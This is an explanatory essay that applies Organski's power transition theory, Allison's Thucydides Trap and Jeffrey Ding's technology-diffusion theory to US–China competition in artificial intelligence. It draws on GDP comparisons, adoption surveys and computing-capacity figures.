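# Power transition theory and the Thucydides Trap applied to US–China competition in artificial intelligence

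## What power transition theory and the Thucydides Trap claim

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, holds that major war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing international order becomes about as strong as the state that leads it. The "Thucydides Trap" is a later and much better-known version of the idea, named by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Writers on US–China relations routinely use both, and have recently applied them to artificial intelligence, because a technology that raised one country's output faster than the other's could change when the two become equally strong, or whether they do at all.

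### Organski's theory

Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid with the dominant power, today the United States, at the top. In *Regional Challenge*, a chapter from the years just after the September 2001 attacks, Kugler and Tamen distinguish this position from hegemony. The dominant power is the strongest state, but it keeps its place by holding together a coalition of states that like the same rules. Below it are a few great powers, which alone have the resources to become challengers. Kugler and Tamen list China, Japan, Russia, the European Union as a whole, and potentially India. Middle powers such as France and Brazil come next, followed by a large number of small states.

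Most great powers never try to change the international order, because its rules suit them well enough. Power transition theorists use the term satisfaction for how far a state accepts the existing order and its own place in it. War between the top two states requires a challenger that is both dissatisfied and near parity, or rough equality of power. The dominant power and its friends shaped the order while the challenger was weak, so the challenger may come to feel that it gets less than its strength now deserves. While it is much weaker, it has to put up with this because it would lose a war, but near parity it has a fair chance of winning. A satisfied state that grows just as fast also gains the power to fight, but has no reason to.

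The usual example of a peaceful power transition is the rise of the United States, whose economy overtook the British Empire's around 1916. A year later the two countries were fighting on the same side. Kugler and Tamen add Western Europe after 1945, where France, Britain and Germany changed places in the economic ranking inside an alliance whose members all accepted the order. The theory is therefore probabilistic, and Kugler and Tamen expect conflict in about half of all overtakings in a well-ordered hierarchy. Their model puts the greatest danger slightly past the point of equality.

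A challenger that is still gaining power has a good reason to wait. Kugler and Tamen write that on Taiwan, China "surely recognizes that time is on its side", and that patience could bring reunification without force. The challenger's dissatisfaction therefore has to outweigh the benefits of waiting. Nobody in this tradition has a good way to tell in advance how strong it must be, which is a serious gap because satisfaction is half of the theory. Kugler and Tamen use alliances, trade and military build-ups as stand-ins for satisfaction, but they concede that researchers agree on little about what makes it rise or fall, and that they cannot forecast it.

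Organski thought that shifts in power come mostly from growth inside states. *U.S.–China Competition*, a recent attempt to update the theory, summarises the three stages through which he thought nations pass. In the stage of "potential power", a country is poor, its government works badly and its people's loyalties are local, which is how small Britain could rule giant India. In "transitional growth", it industrialises, and productivity, cities and nationalism all grow quickly. In "power maturity", it is rich and efficient, but it can still lose ground, as Britain did, when countries that industrialised later catch up. A very large country that starts late will therefore pass smaller ones that started early. On this basis, Organski predicted when China was still very poor that its rise would be "spectacular" and that it would become the most serious threat to Western supremacy.

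Organski disagreed with balance-of-power theory, the older view that peace lasts when rival states or blocs are about equally strong. Both theories accept that neither of two equal rivals can be sure of winning a war. Balance-of-power theorists think this uncertainty deters rivals from fighting, while Organski thought it tempts them to fight, and that peace is safest when one side is so much stronger that the other does not try. The two schools also disagree about how states keep up with one another. In balance-of-power theory, a threatened state can find new allies fairly quickly. In Organski's theory, lasting alliances depend on a shared liking for the international rules, so states cannot change allies at will, and no alliance can do much about a rival whose economy grows three percentage points faster every year. Balance-of-power theory therefore suggests that a China as strong as the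 United States could make the world more stable, while Organski's theory implies that the years when the two are equal are the dangerous ones.

### How the theorists measure power

Organski named population, political efficiency and industrialisation as the main sources of national power. The scholars who followed turned these into a product:

power = population × output per head × political capacity

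Population is the number of people a state can tax, employ and conscript. Output per head is how much each person produces in a year, and a new technology would affect a state's power mainly through this term. A University of Hawaii summary of the theory defines political capacity as the government's ability to control the resources inside its own country. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing the taxes a government collects with what governments of similar economies collect. A score of 1 is average, and 1.2 means the government collects a fifth more than that.

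The first two terms multiplied together equal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Power is therefore GDP adjusted for how well the government can draw on it.

Population changes slowly, output per head changes faster, and political capacity can collapse or recover within a few years. Kugler and Tamen leave political capacity out of their forecasts for that reason, arguing that it can disturb the results but will not determine them. Their population forecast has already gone wrong, even though population should be the most predictable of the three. They argued that the United States could not close the population gap with China because Asian birth rates were higher. By 2021, according to *U.S.–China Competition*, Chinese women were having about 1.2 children each and American women about 1.7. China still has far more people, roughly 1.41 billion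 to 340 million, but the gap is no longer set to widen.

By convention, parity begins when the challenger has 80% of the dominant power's resources. In later work in Organski's tradition, it ends at about 120%, when the former challenger is clearly ahead. These numbers are best treated as the rough edges of a range in which both governments could plausibly expect to win, because nothing changes abruptly at either one.

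### Whether China has reached parity

Applying the formula to China and the United States requires choosing how to convert yuan into dollars. The options are the market exchange rate and purchasing-power parity (a different use of the word "parity"), which corrects for many things being cheaper in China. CEPR, a Washington think tank, illustrates the second method with a car, a washing machine, a hospital visit and a haircut, each counted at the same price in both countries. The latest figures from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are as follows.

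| Measure of GDP | China | United States | China as a share of the US | Place in the 80–120% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates, World Bank, 2025 | $19.5 trillion | $30.8 trillion | 63% | Below it |
| Market exchange rates, IMF estimate, 2026 | $21.5 trillion | $32.6 trillion | 66% | Below it |
| Purchasing-power parity, World Bank, 2025 | $41.3 trillion | $30.8 trillion | 134% | Above it |
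| Purchasing-power parity, IMF estimate, 2026 | $44.6 trillion | $32.6 trillion | 136% | Above it |

At purchasing-power parity, China has therefore already left the danger zone, having overtaken the United States around the mid-2010s, according to data from Our World in Data. At market exchange rates, it has not yet entered the zone, and overtaking may be many years off. If China's GDP in dollars grew two percentage points a year faster than America's, it would rise from 66% to 80% of America's in about ten years.

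The ratio need not climb steadily, either. *U.S.–China Competition* uses figures from 2023 that give a ratio of 72%, well above the latest ones. China's economy grew faster than America's in real terms throughout, so the lower ratio mostly reflects a weaker yuan, higher American inflation and forecasts that turned out too high.

China's GDP can match that of the United States while its people are still much poorer, because it has a little over four times as many people. It needs about 19% of American output per head to reach the 80% mark and about 24% to equal the American total. Its output per head is now about 16% of the American level at market exchange rates and about 33% at purchasing-power parity.

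The right conversion depends on what the power is for. A government pays soldiers and shipyard workers in its own currency at local wages, so purchasing-power parity is the better measure of that spending. Imported machinery, foreign aid and overseas investments are priced on world markets, so the exchange rate is the better measure for those. Neither measure is conclusive, but purchasing-power parity alone would imply that the most dangerous years passed in the last decade without a war and that China is now well ahead, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In the Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index for 2023, which *U.S.–China Competition* cites, the United States still led China in both economic and military capability.

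Political capacity could also change the answer, despite what Kugler and Tamen say about leaving it out. At market rates, China would enter the band if its government were about 21% better than Washington at mobilising resources. At purchasing-power parity, it would drop back into the band if its government were about 12% worse. *U.S.–China Competition* compares the two governments on the World Bank's governance indicators, and the United States scores higher on all six. But those indicators cover things such as free expression and the rule of law, which are weak measures of how much a state can extract from its economy.

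The accuracy of forecasts in this literature depends on how economic size is measured. Kugler and Tammen expected China to overtake the United States in thirty to fifty years. China did so in little more than a decade at purchasing power parity, though their forecast could still come true at market exchange rates.

### Allison's Thucydides Trap

Allison used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" in the *Financial Times* in 2012 and made it the subject of his 2017 book, *Destined for War*. According to Kennedy's *What Is the Thucydides Trap?* (2026), the core claim is that when a rising power begins to challenge a ruling one, tension and fear grow, and so does the risk of war. Allison identified 16 cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. Scholars dispute both his selection of cases and his count. The phrase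 has spread nonetheless, and Xi Jinping used it in May 2026.

In IGCC's *The Shadow of the Thucydides Trap after China's Fifth Plenum*, James Lee, a political scientist at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, calls the trap a revival of Organski's power transition theory. But Allison changed the mechanism. In Organski's version, a dissatisfied challenger attacks to change the rules, while the dominant power has no such motive because it likes them. Allison gives much more weight to the ruling power's fear, which grows as the rising state becomes more self-important and wants more respect. The Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia (FPRI, 2017) writes that this fear moves the defenders of the existing order to take a stand. From there, the ruling power could easily start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

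Allison also dropped much of Organski's theory, which makes the trap easier to apply but harder to test. The trap has no 80% threshold, and a frightened rival may confront a challenger even if the challenger is satisfied with the existing order.

The difference matters for policy. Kugler and Tamen think the main goal of American foreign policy should be a satisfied China, because neither side can do much about relative growth but both can change how satisfied China is. They welcomed China's entry into the World Trade Organization, but warned that countries linked only by trade agreements fight as often as countries with none, and suggested that China might one day join NATO or a similar organization. If Allison is right, a satisfied China would not be enough, since Washington's own fear could still lead to war. FPRI raises the possibility that leaders who come to believe in the trap will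 help bring it about.

In *Did Thucydides believe in Thucydides' trap?*, Lee (2019) went back to the Greek and concluded that translators had misled modern readers about the cause of the war. The familiar translation gives the real cause as "the growth of the power of Athens" and the alarm this caused in Sparta, which sounds like a theory of rising powers. Lee reads "growth" as the expansion of the Athenian Empire through conquests and subject cities, not a shift in the distribution of capabilities between Athens and Sparta. Expansion is something leaders choose. In the more recent IGCC essay, Lee stresses how much attention Thucydides gives to individuals such as Themistocles and Pericles, who built up the empire and took Athens into the war, and infers that different leaders could have avoided it. Lee does not accuse the translators of pushing a theory, since they were not thinking about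 political science.

If Lee is right, Organski's theory is little affected, because it attributes shifts in power to industrialisation, which neither Athens nor Sparta experienced. Allison's argument is weakened more, because the name "Thucydides Trap" gives it the authority of an ancient case that, on Lee's reading, does not fit it. Lee still thinks that shifts in power matter between the United States and China, but specifically through their effect on the dispute over Taiwan, which began long before China was strong. As China has grown stronger, the threat to Taipei has increased, and Washington has responded with firmer commitments to the island's security. Lee considers some of these commitments inconsistent with Washington's policy of recognising only Beijing as the government of China.

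## How technology changes national power: invention or wide adoption

In the power transition theorists' formula, a new technology affects national power mainly through output per head. The formula does not explain why an invention should help one great power more than another when other countries can usually copy it in the end. Scholars in an older school of thought argue that the country that invents and dominates a new industry gains the most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the bigger gains go to the country that uses a new technology most widely. If Ding is right, the AI competition depends on how many ordinary firms and offices use the models well, rather than on who builds the best ones, as the older view implies.

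### The two pathways

The older view is leading-sector theory, which Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson did most to develop. A leading sector, such as cotton textiles or synthetic dyes in their day, is a new, fast-growing industry based on a recent invention. The country whose firms enter the industry first faces little competition for a while. Its firms can charge high prices at home and abroad, and the profits pay for more research, bigger firms and sometimes a bigger navy. Foreign firms eventually learn to make the same goods, so prices fall and the advantage shrinks. The country that dominates the next group of new industries becomes the next leader.

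Ding starts instead from general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and prompt further inventions. Their early versions do little for national output. *China's AI Implementation Gap* gives the example of electricity, which raised productivity only after people had improved power generation, reorganised factories and invented appliances such as refrigerators and washing machines. Every industry has to work out its own uses, which takes decades and many engineers. The country where this diffusion happens fastest pulls ahead in productivity, even if another country made the original breakthrough.

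| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Early, while the industry is new | Decades after the technology appears |
| Where the winner is ahead | Invention and world market share | Adoption across the economy |
| Breadth of growth | A few new industries | Many industries, old and new |
| Institutions that help most | Top research centres and close ties with the key industry | Broad engineering education, technical associations and common standards |

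A small improvement across much of the economy can add more to national growth than rapid growth in one small industry. In a hypothetical example, an industry that makes up 2% of the economy and grows by 10% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to national growth. A technology that raises output by 1% a year across half the economy adds 0.5 points.

Ding calls the institutions in the last cell of the table "skill infrastructure", meaning the education, training and standards that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. The pool must be wide because refitting a country's factories takes many more people than founding an industry, which a few brilliant researchers can do.

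A country that dominates an invention may also spread it quickly, in which case the two theories predict the same winner. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise this possibility in the *Asia Policy* roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The cases that help decide between the theories are therefore those in which one country led in the new industries and another led in adoption. Ding's study of three industrial revolutions includes two such cases, Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1980s.

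### How the United States overtook Britain, 1870–1914

Britain was the leading industrial power in 1870, but by the First World War the United States had overtaken it in productivity. The famous new industries of the period were chemicals and electrical equipment. Germany dominated chemicals, and its firms made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs. If dominance of a leading sector determined which country led in productivity, Germany should have become the leader.

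Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools, the powered lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal to shape. With accurate enough tools, a factory could make interchangeable parts, which fitted any copy of a product without being filed by hand. American armouries developed the method for guns. Makers of sewing machines, typewriters and bicycles adopted it later, followed by car makers. Because all these firms cut metal in much the same way, an improvement a toolmaker made for one customer soon reached the others.

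The timing fits this explanation better than one based on electricity. Power stations were running by the early 1880s, but most American factories did not get large productivity gains from electric motors until the 1920s, after they had changed their layouts. That was too late to explain a lead that existed by 1914. Interchangeable manufacture was already decades old by 1880, so it had had time to spread.

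American productivity growth was also spread across the economy. Ding reports that industries built around "great inventions" such as electricity, chemicals and the internal combustion engine accounted for only 29% of it between 1899 and 1909. Even in chemicals, where the star scientists were German, the Americans gained by scaling up basic processes across many industries, according to Wei and Solingen's account of Ding's book.

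The United States had 6 engineering schools in 1862 and 126 in 1917. Congress helped in 1862 by granting land to the states to fund colleges that taught agriculture and "the mechanic arts". Engineers' associations worked on common standards for things like screw threads, so that a part from one workshop would fit a machine from another. Germany's universities and technical schools were stronger in frontier science, but Ding thinks the large number of competent American mechanical engineers mattered more.

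This is good evidence against the idea that whoever dominates a leading sector becomes the economic leader, but weaker evidence that engineering schools caused the American rise. The United States also had cheap raw materials and a huge home market for standard goods, both of which make interchangeable parts more profitable. And a country that is growing quickly will open more engineering schools. Wei and Solingen similarly complain that Ding tends to identify the right institutions by looking back at which countries succeeded.

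### Britain, Japan and a wider sample

Ding argues that Britain's rise followed a similar pattern. Cotton was the leading sector, but Britain became preeminent in the early nineteenth century, as mechanisation spread through many trades. France had more distinguished schools for scientists and elite engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people, and associations that brought engineers together with scientists and entrepreneurs.

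Japan never overtook the United States, although its firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s and many Americans expected it to. American businesses adopted computers faster and in more parts of the economy, particularly services, and American universities produced large numbers of computer science graduates. The United States then had a productivity boom in the 1990s that Japan did not share.

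All three cases concern great powers, so Ding added a statistical chapter on a broader set of countries. Using computers as the general-purpose technology, he found that countries with stronger education in software engineering use them more widely. This suggests that the link between skills and adoption is not limited to the three historical cases. But the test covers only that part of Ding's argument. It does not show that wide computer use made any country an economic leader, and rich countries tend to have both more computers and better universities.

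### Is the United States better placed to spread AI?

In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies and that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in AI. The evidence in *China's AI Implementation Gap* comes mostly from earlier digital technologies. On an international index of access to and use of information technology, China ranked 83rd and the United States 16th. In 2018, over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based prediction to improve their business.

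The other half of the case concerns skills. China graduates more science and engineering students than America, but its pool of AI practitioners was less than half as large, and its labour ministry reported a shortage of 5 million. Many Chinese universities lacked the computers and data to give students practical experience. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers in American universities and companies wrote more than twice as many joint AI papers as their Chinese counterparts.

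Ding also blames Chinese policy. Censorship and requirements to keep data inside the country cut small firms off from foreign cloud services, and large state-owned firms were reluctant to hand their data to outside providers. Draft rules in April 2023 would have required developers to verify that their training data was true, which is close to impossible when the data includes much of the internet. The government later relaxed some of these provisions.

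Most of these figures are from before ChatGPT, and the cloud figures may be the most outdated. A Chinese firm can now download a capable model and run it on its own servers, which avoids much of the worry about outside providers. Ding also notes that slow adoption was not unique to China. In a six-country survey from April 2024, only 7% of Americans said they used ChatGPT daily.

China's policy has moved towards Ding's position. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which mainly promotes the use of AI in industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It is unclear whether the plan will work. Beijing also subsidised cloud computing, but Ding found that its controls on information still held adoption back. Officials with a target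 to meet may also count any use as a success. Victor Seow, a historian of technology who took part in the roundtable, asks what counts as successful uptake, and by whose metrics.

That question matters a great deal for the current surveys, which give very different answers:

- The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in China in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population.
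- Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), put use among working-age people in the second half of 2025 at about 16% in China and 28% in the United States.
- Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), found that about 55% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2025.

The United States has a higher share of people using AI than China, both in the two surveys of people and in Microsoft's data. China appears ahead when the Chinese government's figure is compared with Microsoft's figure for the United States. Microsoft bases its estimates on use of its own products, adjusted for their market share, so it probably misses many people who use only Chinese apps. China has far more users in total on any of these measures, but the share matters more for productivity.

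Programming gives a more direct comparison. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in over 80 million contributions to open-source Python projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions from American contributors and about 12% of those from Chinese ones. This supports Ding's view, though Chinese programmers who post on GitHub may not be typical, and the data stop before the releases of 2025 and 2026.

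None of these numbers measures output, which can grow much less than use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. Ding's theory predicts this gap in the early years of a general-purpose technology, and it appeared even in software, where adoption is unusually deep. An American lead of ten or twenty percentage points in use may therefore have produced a much smaller lead in productivity so far.

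On balance, the evidence still favours the United States, but less clearly than Ding's older indicators did. The adoption figures cover only the first few years of a process that took decades in each historical case.

### Objections to Ding's theory

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors but doubts that the theory can help governments identify important technologies in advance. He argues that a government in 1870 could not have known that machine tools were a general-purpose technology, as historians now do, and that a government today might back AI when green energy turns out to matter more. Ding replies that researchers have found early signs, such as how many classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. One study of job advertisements found that machine learning was more likely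 to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. This seems to answer Drezner's objection well enough, at least for AI.

Drezner's point about time is harder to answer. If a power transition begins decades before anyone can see it, elected politicians have little reason to act. Ding cites the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law on semiconductors and research, as a long-term investment that Congress did make, provided the government carries it out in full. Ding also says governments can avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, Ding leaves it to policymakers to use the findings.

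The lag may also be getting shorter. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years and finds that the lag has fallen over time, most sharply in developing economies. But these economies still use new technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones. AI reached China almost at once, so the relevant gap is in how intensively Chinese firms use it, which is the subject of Ding's theory.

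Drezner also complains that the book is "devoid of politics". Adoption creates losers as well as winners, and governments have to choose between them. Wei and Solingen add that politicians sometimes block a technology on purpose, citing the Trump administration's efforts against renewable energy. Ding largely concedes the point. His starting hypothesis is that the benefits of wide adoption are spread thinly over many industries, so nobody lobbies hard for it, while a single favoured industry lobbies very hard. He suggests that decentralised systems of science and education might cope better with this. This is plausible, but Ding has not tested it.

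David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, offers a simpler explanation for Japan's failure: Japan was too small. With at most half of America's population, it needed at least twice America's output per head to match its GDP. China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's output per head. Ding replies that a great power needs efficiency as well as size, because a state with a very large population has to spend heavily on welfare and internal security before it can project power abroad. Ding considers Japan a serious challenger because, at its peak in the early 1990s, its output per head was around 85% of America's and its GDP was 71% of America's. China's GDP is now about 65% of America's.

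Those two figures for Japan must come from different ways of converting yen into dollars. With half of America's population and 85% of its output per head, Japan would have had a GDP about 43% of the American total, not 71%. The higher figure reflects the very strong yen of the time. Ding is right that China is much further behind in efficiency than Japan was, but Kang's arithmetic is more relevant to a theory that measures power by total output. Japan never reached the 80% mark, even by the higher figure.

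Kang also uses one of the book's own statistics as evidence against its argument. Growth in total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, accounted for 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007, so the growth did not come only from adding workers and machines. But productivity growth has since slowed. According to Ding's essay on the implementation gap, it averaged 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis and 0.7% in the decade after it. Growth slowed in most other countries too, but China can no longer count on the earlier rate that supported Kang's argument.

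Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. Ding's response in the roundtable does not address this question, though it may be the most important one for the theory. Skill infrastructure matters because firms need people who can fit a technology to their business. If AI agents can do that work, a shortage of 5 million specialists would matter much less, and the historical lag could shrink to a few years. The gap between coding and releases suggests that this has not happened yet, even in software. The three industrial revolutions are a poor guide to whether it will, because earlier technologies such as steam engines and lathes could not install themselves.

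### Economic leadership is not war

Ding's theory explains which great power leads in productivity, but not why great powers go to war. It does not address whether the challenger is satisfied with the international order or whether the dominant power is afraid. Two of its cases, the United States overtaking Britain and Japan challenging the United States, involved no war between the rivals. Ding concentrates on economic power because it is the easiest kind to convert into others, including military strength, according to the interview in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. *Engines of Power* (2023), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, argues that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly, and favour those that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology.

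Ding's work is mainly useful to power transition theory for estimating when parity might come. Suppose the Chinese and American economies would otherwise grow at the same pace, but better use of AI adds a percentage point to one country's annual growth for twenty years. If that country is China, its GDP at market exchange rates rises from 66% of America's to about 80%, where parity begins. If it is the United States, the ratio falls to about 54%.

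## What Chinese and American writers say AI will do to the transition

Chinese and American writers mostly agree that AI matters to the power transition, but they make three different claims about how. The first is that whichever country wins in AI will be the dominant power. The second is that AI only changes the pace of a transition already under way. The third is that AI changes what makes a country powerful, so comparing GDP will become less informative. Many writers switch between these claims, though each needs different evidence. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* finds "no clear consensus" in either capital.

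### AI decides who leads

Before ChatGPT existed, the American strategist Graham Allison and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020) that China was already America's peer in both commercial and military AI, and that most Americans had not noticed. A chapter from the US National Defense University's NDU Press (2020) warned that if China came to dominate global flows of information, it would have a clear advantage in replacing the United States as the leading great power.

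Some Chinese writers are just as emphatic. Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng (2026), of Renmin University in Beijing, wrote in *China Daily* that seizing the initiative in AI directly decides a country's place in future global competition. Yu (2026) reports in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article for the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, that Xi Jinping considers AI a major driver of a new industrial transformation and its faster development a strategic question for China.

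Rush Doshi, an American scholar who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, draws on many such official texts in *The Long Game* (2021). He concludes that Chinese leaders believe industrial revolutions reorder the great powers and see the current one as a chance to overtake the West. One difficulty with this interpretation is that party documents are also meant to motivate officials. A leader who wants local governments to spend more on AI has good reason to call it decisive, whatever the leader privately expects.

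The claim resembles leading-sector theory, and Ding's historical cases count against it, since Germany dominated the chemical industry without becoming the economic leader. Several Chinese scholars are closer to Ding's position. Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, suggests in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* that resilience in innovation may matter more than breakthroughs. According to *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, also at Renmin University, wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. This differs from Ding's theory, which is mainly about diffusion at home.

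*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that governments and companies are competing for supremacy without a clear idea of what winning would look like or what it would bring. Without a definition of winning, it is hard to test whether the winner leads the world.

### Have the two countries reached parity in AI?

Even the simpler question of who is ahead has no single answer. The headline on the Chinese version of Shen and Dong's article puts the gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7%. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

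The gap in computing is far larger. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. That compares only two sites, but national figures also show a large American lead. Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a Federal Reserve report from October 2025 that gives the United States about 74% of the world's advanced AI computing power and China about 14%. Private investment in AI in 2024 was even more uneven, at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

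These measures disagree because they track different things. A model's quality depends partly on good ideas, which spread quickly, and a laboratory with a modest number of chips can train a very good model. Computing capacity also limits how many people and firms can use the model at once and how many experiments researchers can run. Computing capacity is therefore closer to what power transition theorists mean by resources, and China's is far below 80% of the American level. The three-month figure cannot be converted into a percentage of power.

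The race is close if having the best model decides everything, but if wide use matters more, China's shortage of computing power is its bigger problem. A country has to run its models on a very large scale before they can raise output across the economy.

### AI changes the pace

The claim about pace is the easiest to connect to power transition theory. China's GDP at market exchange rates is about 65% of America's. The time it needs to reach a higher share is roughly

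years = ln(target share ÷ current share) ÷ difference in annual growth

where ln is the natural logarithm and the difference is a decimal, so two percentage points is 0.02.

| China's lead in annual growth | Years to 80% of US GDP | Years to 100% | Years to 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 21 | 43 | 61 |
| 2 percentage points | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| 3 percentage points | 7 | 14 | 20 |

AI affects these dates only by changing the difference in growth between the two countries. If it adds two points a year to growth in both, both become much richer and parity comes no sooner. Suppose that without AI, China would have grown two points a year faster than the United States. If AI then adds one point more to American growth than to Chinese growth, the wait for parity doubles from about 10 years to 21. If the extra point goes to China, the wait falls to 7 years.

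China would spend about 40 years between 80% and 120% of American GDP if its economy grew one percentage point a year faster than America's, but only 13 or 14 years if it grew three points faster. If each year near parity is equally dangerous, faster Chinese growth would make the danger come sooner but reduce the total. It would be worse overall only if the speed frightened governments or left them too little time to adjust.

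Chinese writers disagree about whether AI will speed up or slow down the transition. Mo (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping International Politics*, says that AI is helping China upgrade its traditional industries and make breakthroughs in new ones, which should speed up the transition. Hou and Lan (2024), in *AI influencing ties between China and US*, expected AI to increase imbalances of power and accused the United States of using it to its own advantage. In that case, AI would slow the transition. Wang Fan, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, told a conference that the arrival and use of disruptive technology would be the tipping point for sudden global change, according to Chen's (2025) report for the *Global Times* website. None of the three estimates how much AI would add to either country's growth, though the argument depends on it.

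Huang Qixuan, a political economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has argued that power transitions produce major technological change, because rival governments spend heavily on research when they feel threatened. Current spending on chips fits this argument well. If Huang is right, the US–China transition is partly causing the advances in AI that are expected to change its pace.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted with the American Political Science Association, makes the most direct link to Organski's tradition. It argues that AI acts on factors already in the theory (population, economic output and political capacity), so the theory needs little change to accommodate it. The argument is conceptual and includes no estimates, but the formula shows why it could matter. If AI raised China's output per head by 12% relative to America's, and made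 its government 10% better, relative to Washington, at collecting taxes and directing resources, China's power would rise from 65% to 80% of America's, because the terms multiply (65 × 1.12 × 1.10 = 80). Neither change alone would be enough to reach 80%.

The high cost of AI could also weaken the country that pays for it. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, Schmidt and two co-authors, the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, described the United States and China as two AI "empires". According to the Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), they think the outcome may depend on who can afford the race rather than who first builds artificial general intelligence. America has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips.

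Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt's main historical example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that Britain launched in 1906. It was better than any other warship afloat, but it also made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. They generalise this into a trilemma, in which a great power can afford any two of technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare, but struggles to pay for all three. In 2024 the United States spent more on interest on its debt (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion).

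The comparison fits the United States less well than it first appears, because the British government paid for its battleships, whereas American investors pay for most American AI. CFR, the New York think tank, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. A collapse in AI shares would hurt the American economy, but it would not directly force Washington to choose between data centres and aircraft carriers. China's position is closer to Britain's, because state banks provide much more of the money. The Chinese editors who introduced the translation objected instead that calling China an empire reflects Western ideological bias.

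### AI changes what power is

*National Power After AI*, a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, criticises the habit of asking whether AI will improve each country's existing forces and firms by, say, 10%. It compares a major technology to a change in the natural environment, which can make a useless trait valuable. Railways, for instance, benefited countries that had the raw materials for steel. The report suggests that AI may similarly benefit authoritarian governments because of the data they already collect on their own people.

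The report's most important possibility is that machines will gradually replace human mental work. This would be a serious problem for the power transition formula, in which China's biggest advantage is its population. If AI systems did much of the work, a large population would count for less, and chips and electricity would count for more. On current figures, the greater importance of chips would favour the United States.

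Power could also move away from states. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel, Kornprobst and T.V. Paul, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. In a "systemic" transition, the only kind Organski's theory covers, one great power gains on another. In an "institutional" transition, the rules change, as they would if China took over leadership of the International Monetary Fund and began lending without conditions. In a "systems" transition, different kinds of actor become important. AI could bring this about by giving companies, campaign groups and very rich individuals more influence.

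This is plausible for some purposes, since a few companies now build the leading American models. But a company with a powerful model still needs a government's permission to build data centres and sell abroad. He and his colleagues concede that Washington and Beijing still act as though great powers are what matters. They also accept that a state with a monopoly on an unbeatable weapon would undermine their argument, though they think advanced technology spreads too quickly for this to happen soon.

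Yan Xuetong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that digital technology had created new ways to protect a country, make it rich and win international support, and that competition over this technology had replaced ideology as the main driver of US–China rivalry (Yan, 2020). In *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (2026), Yan predicts that the two countries will compete most intensely in cyberspace and AI, that the gap in their overall power will narrow, and that the risk of direct war will be low.

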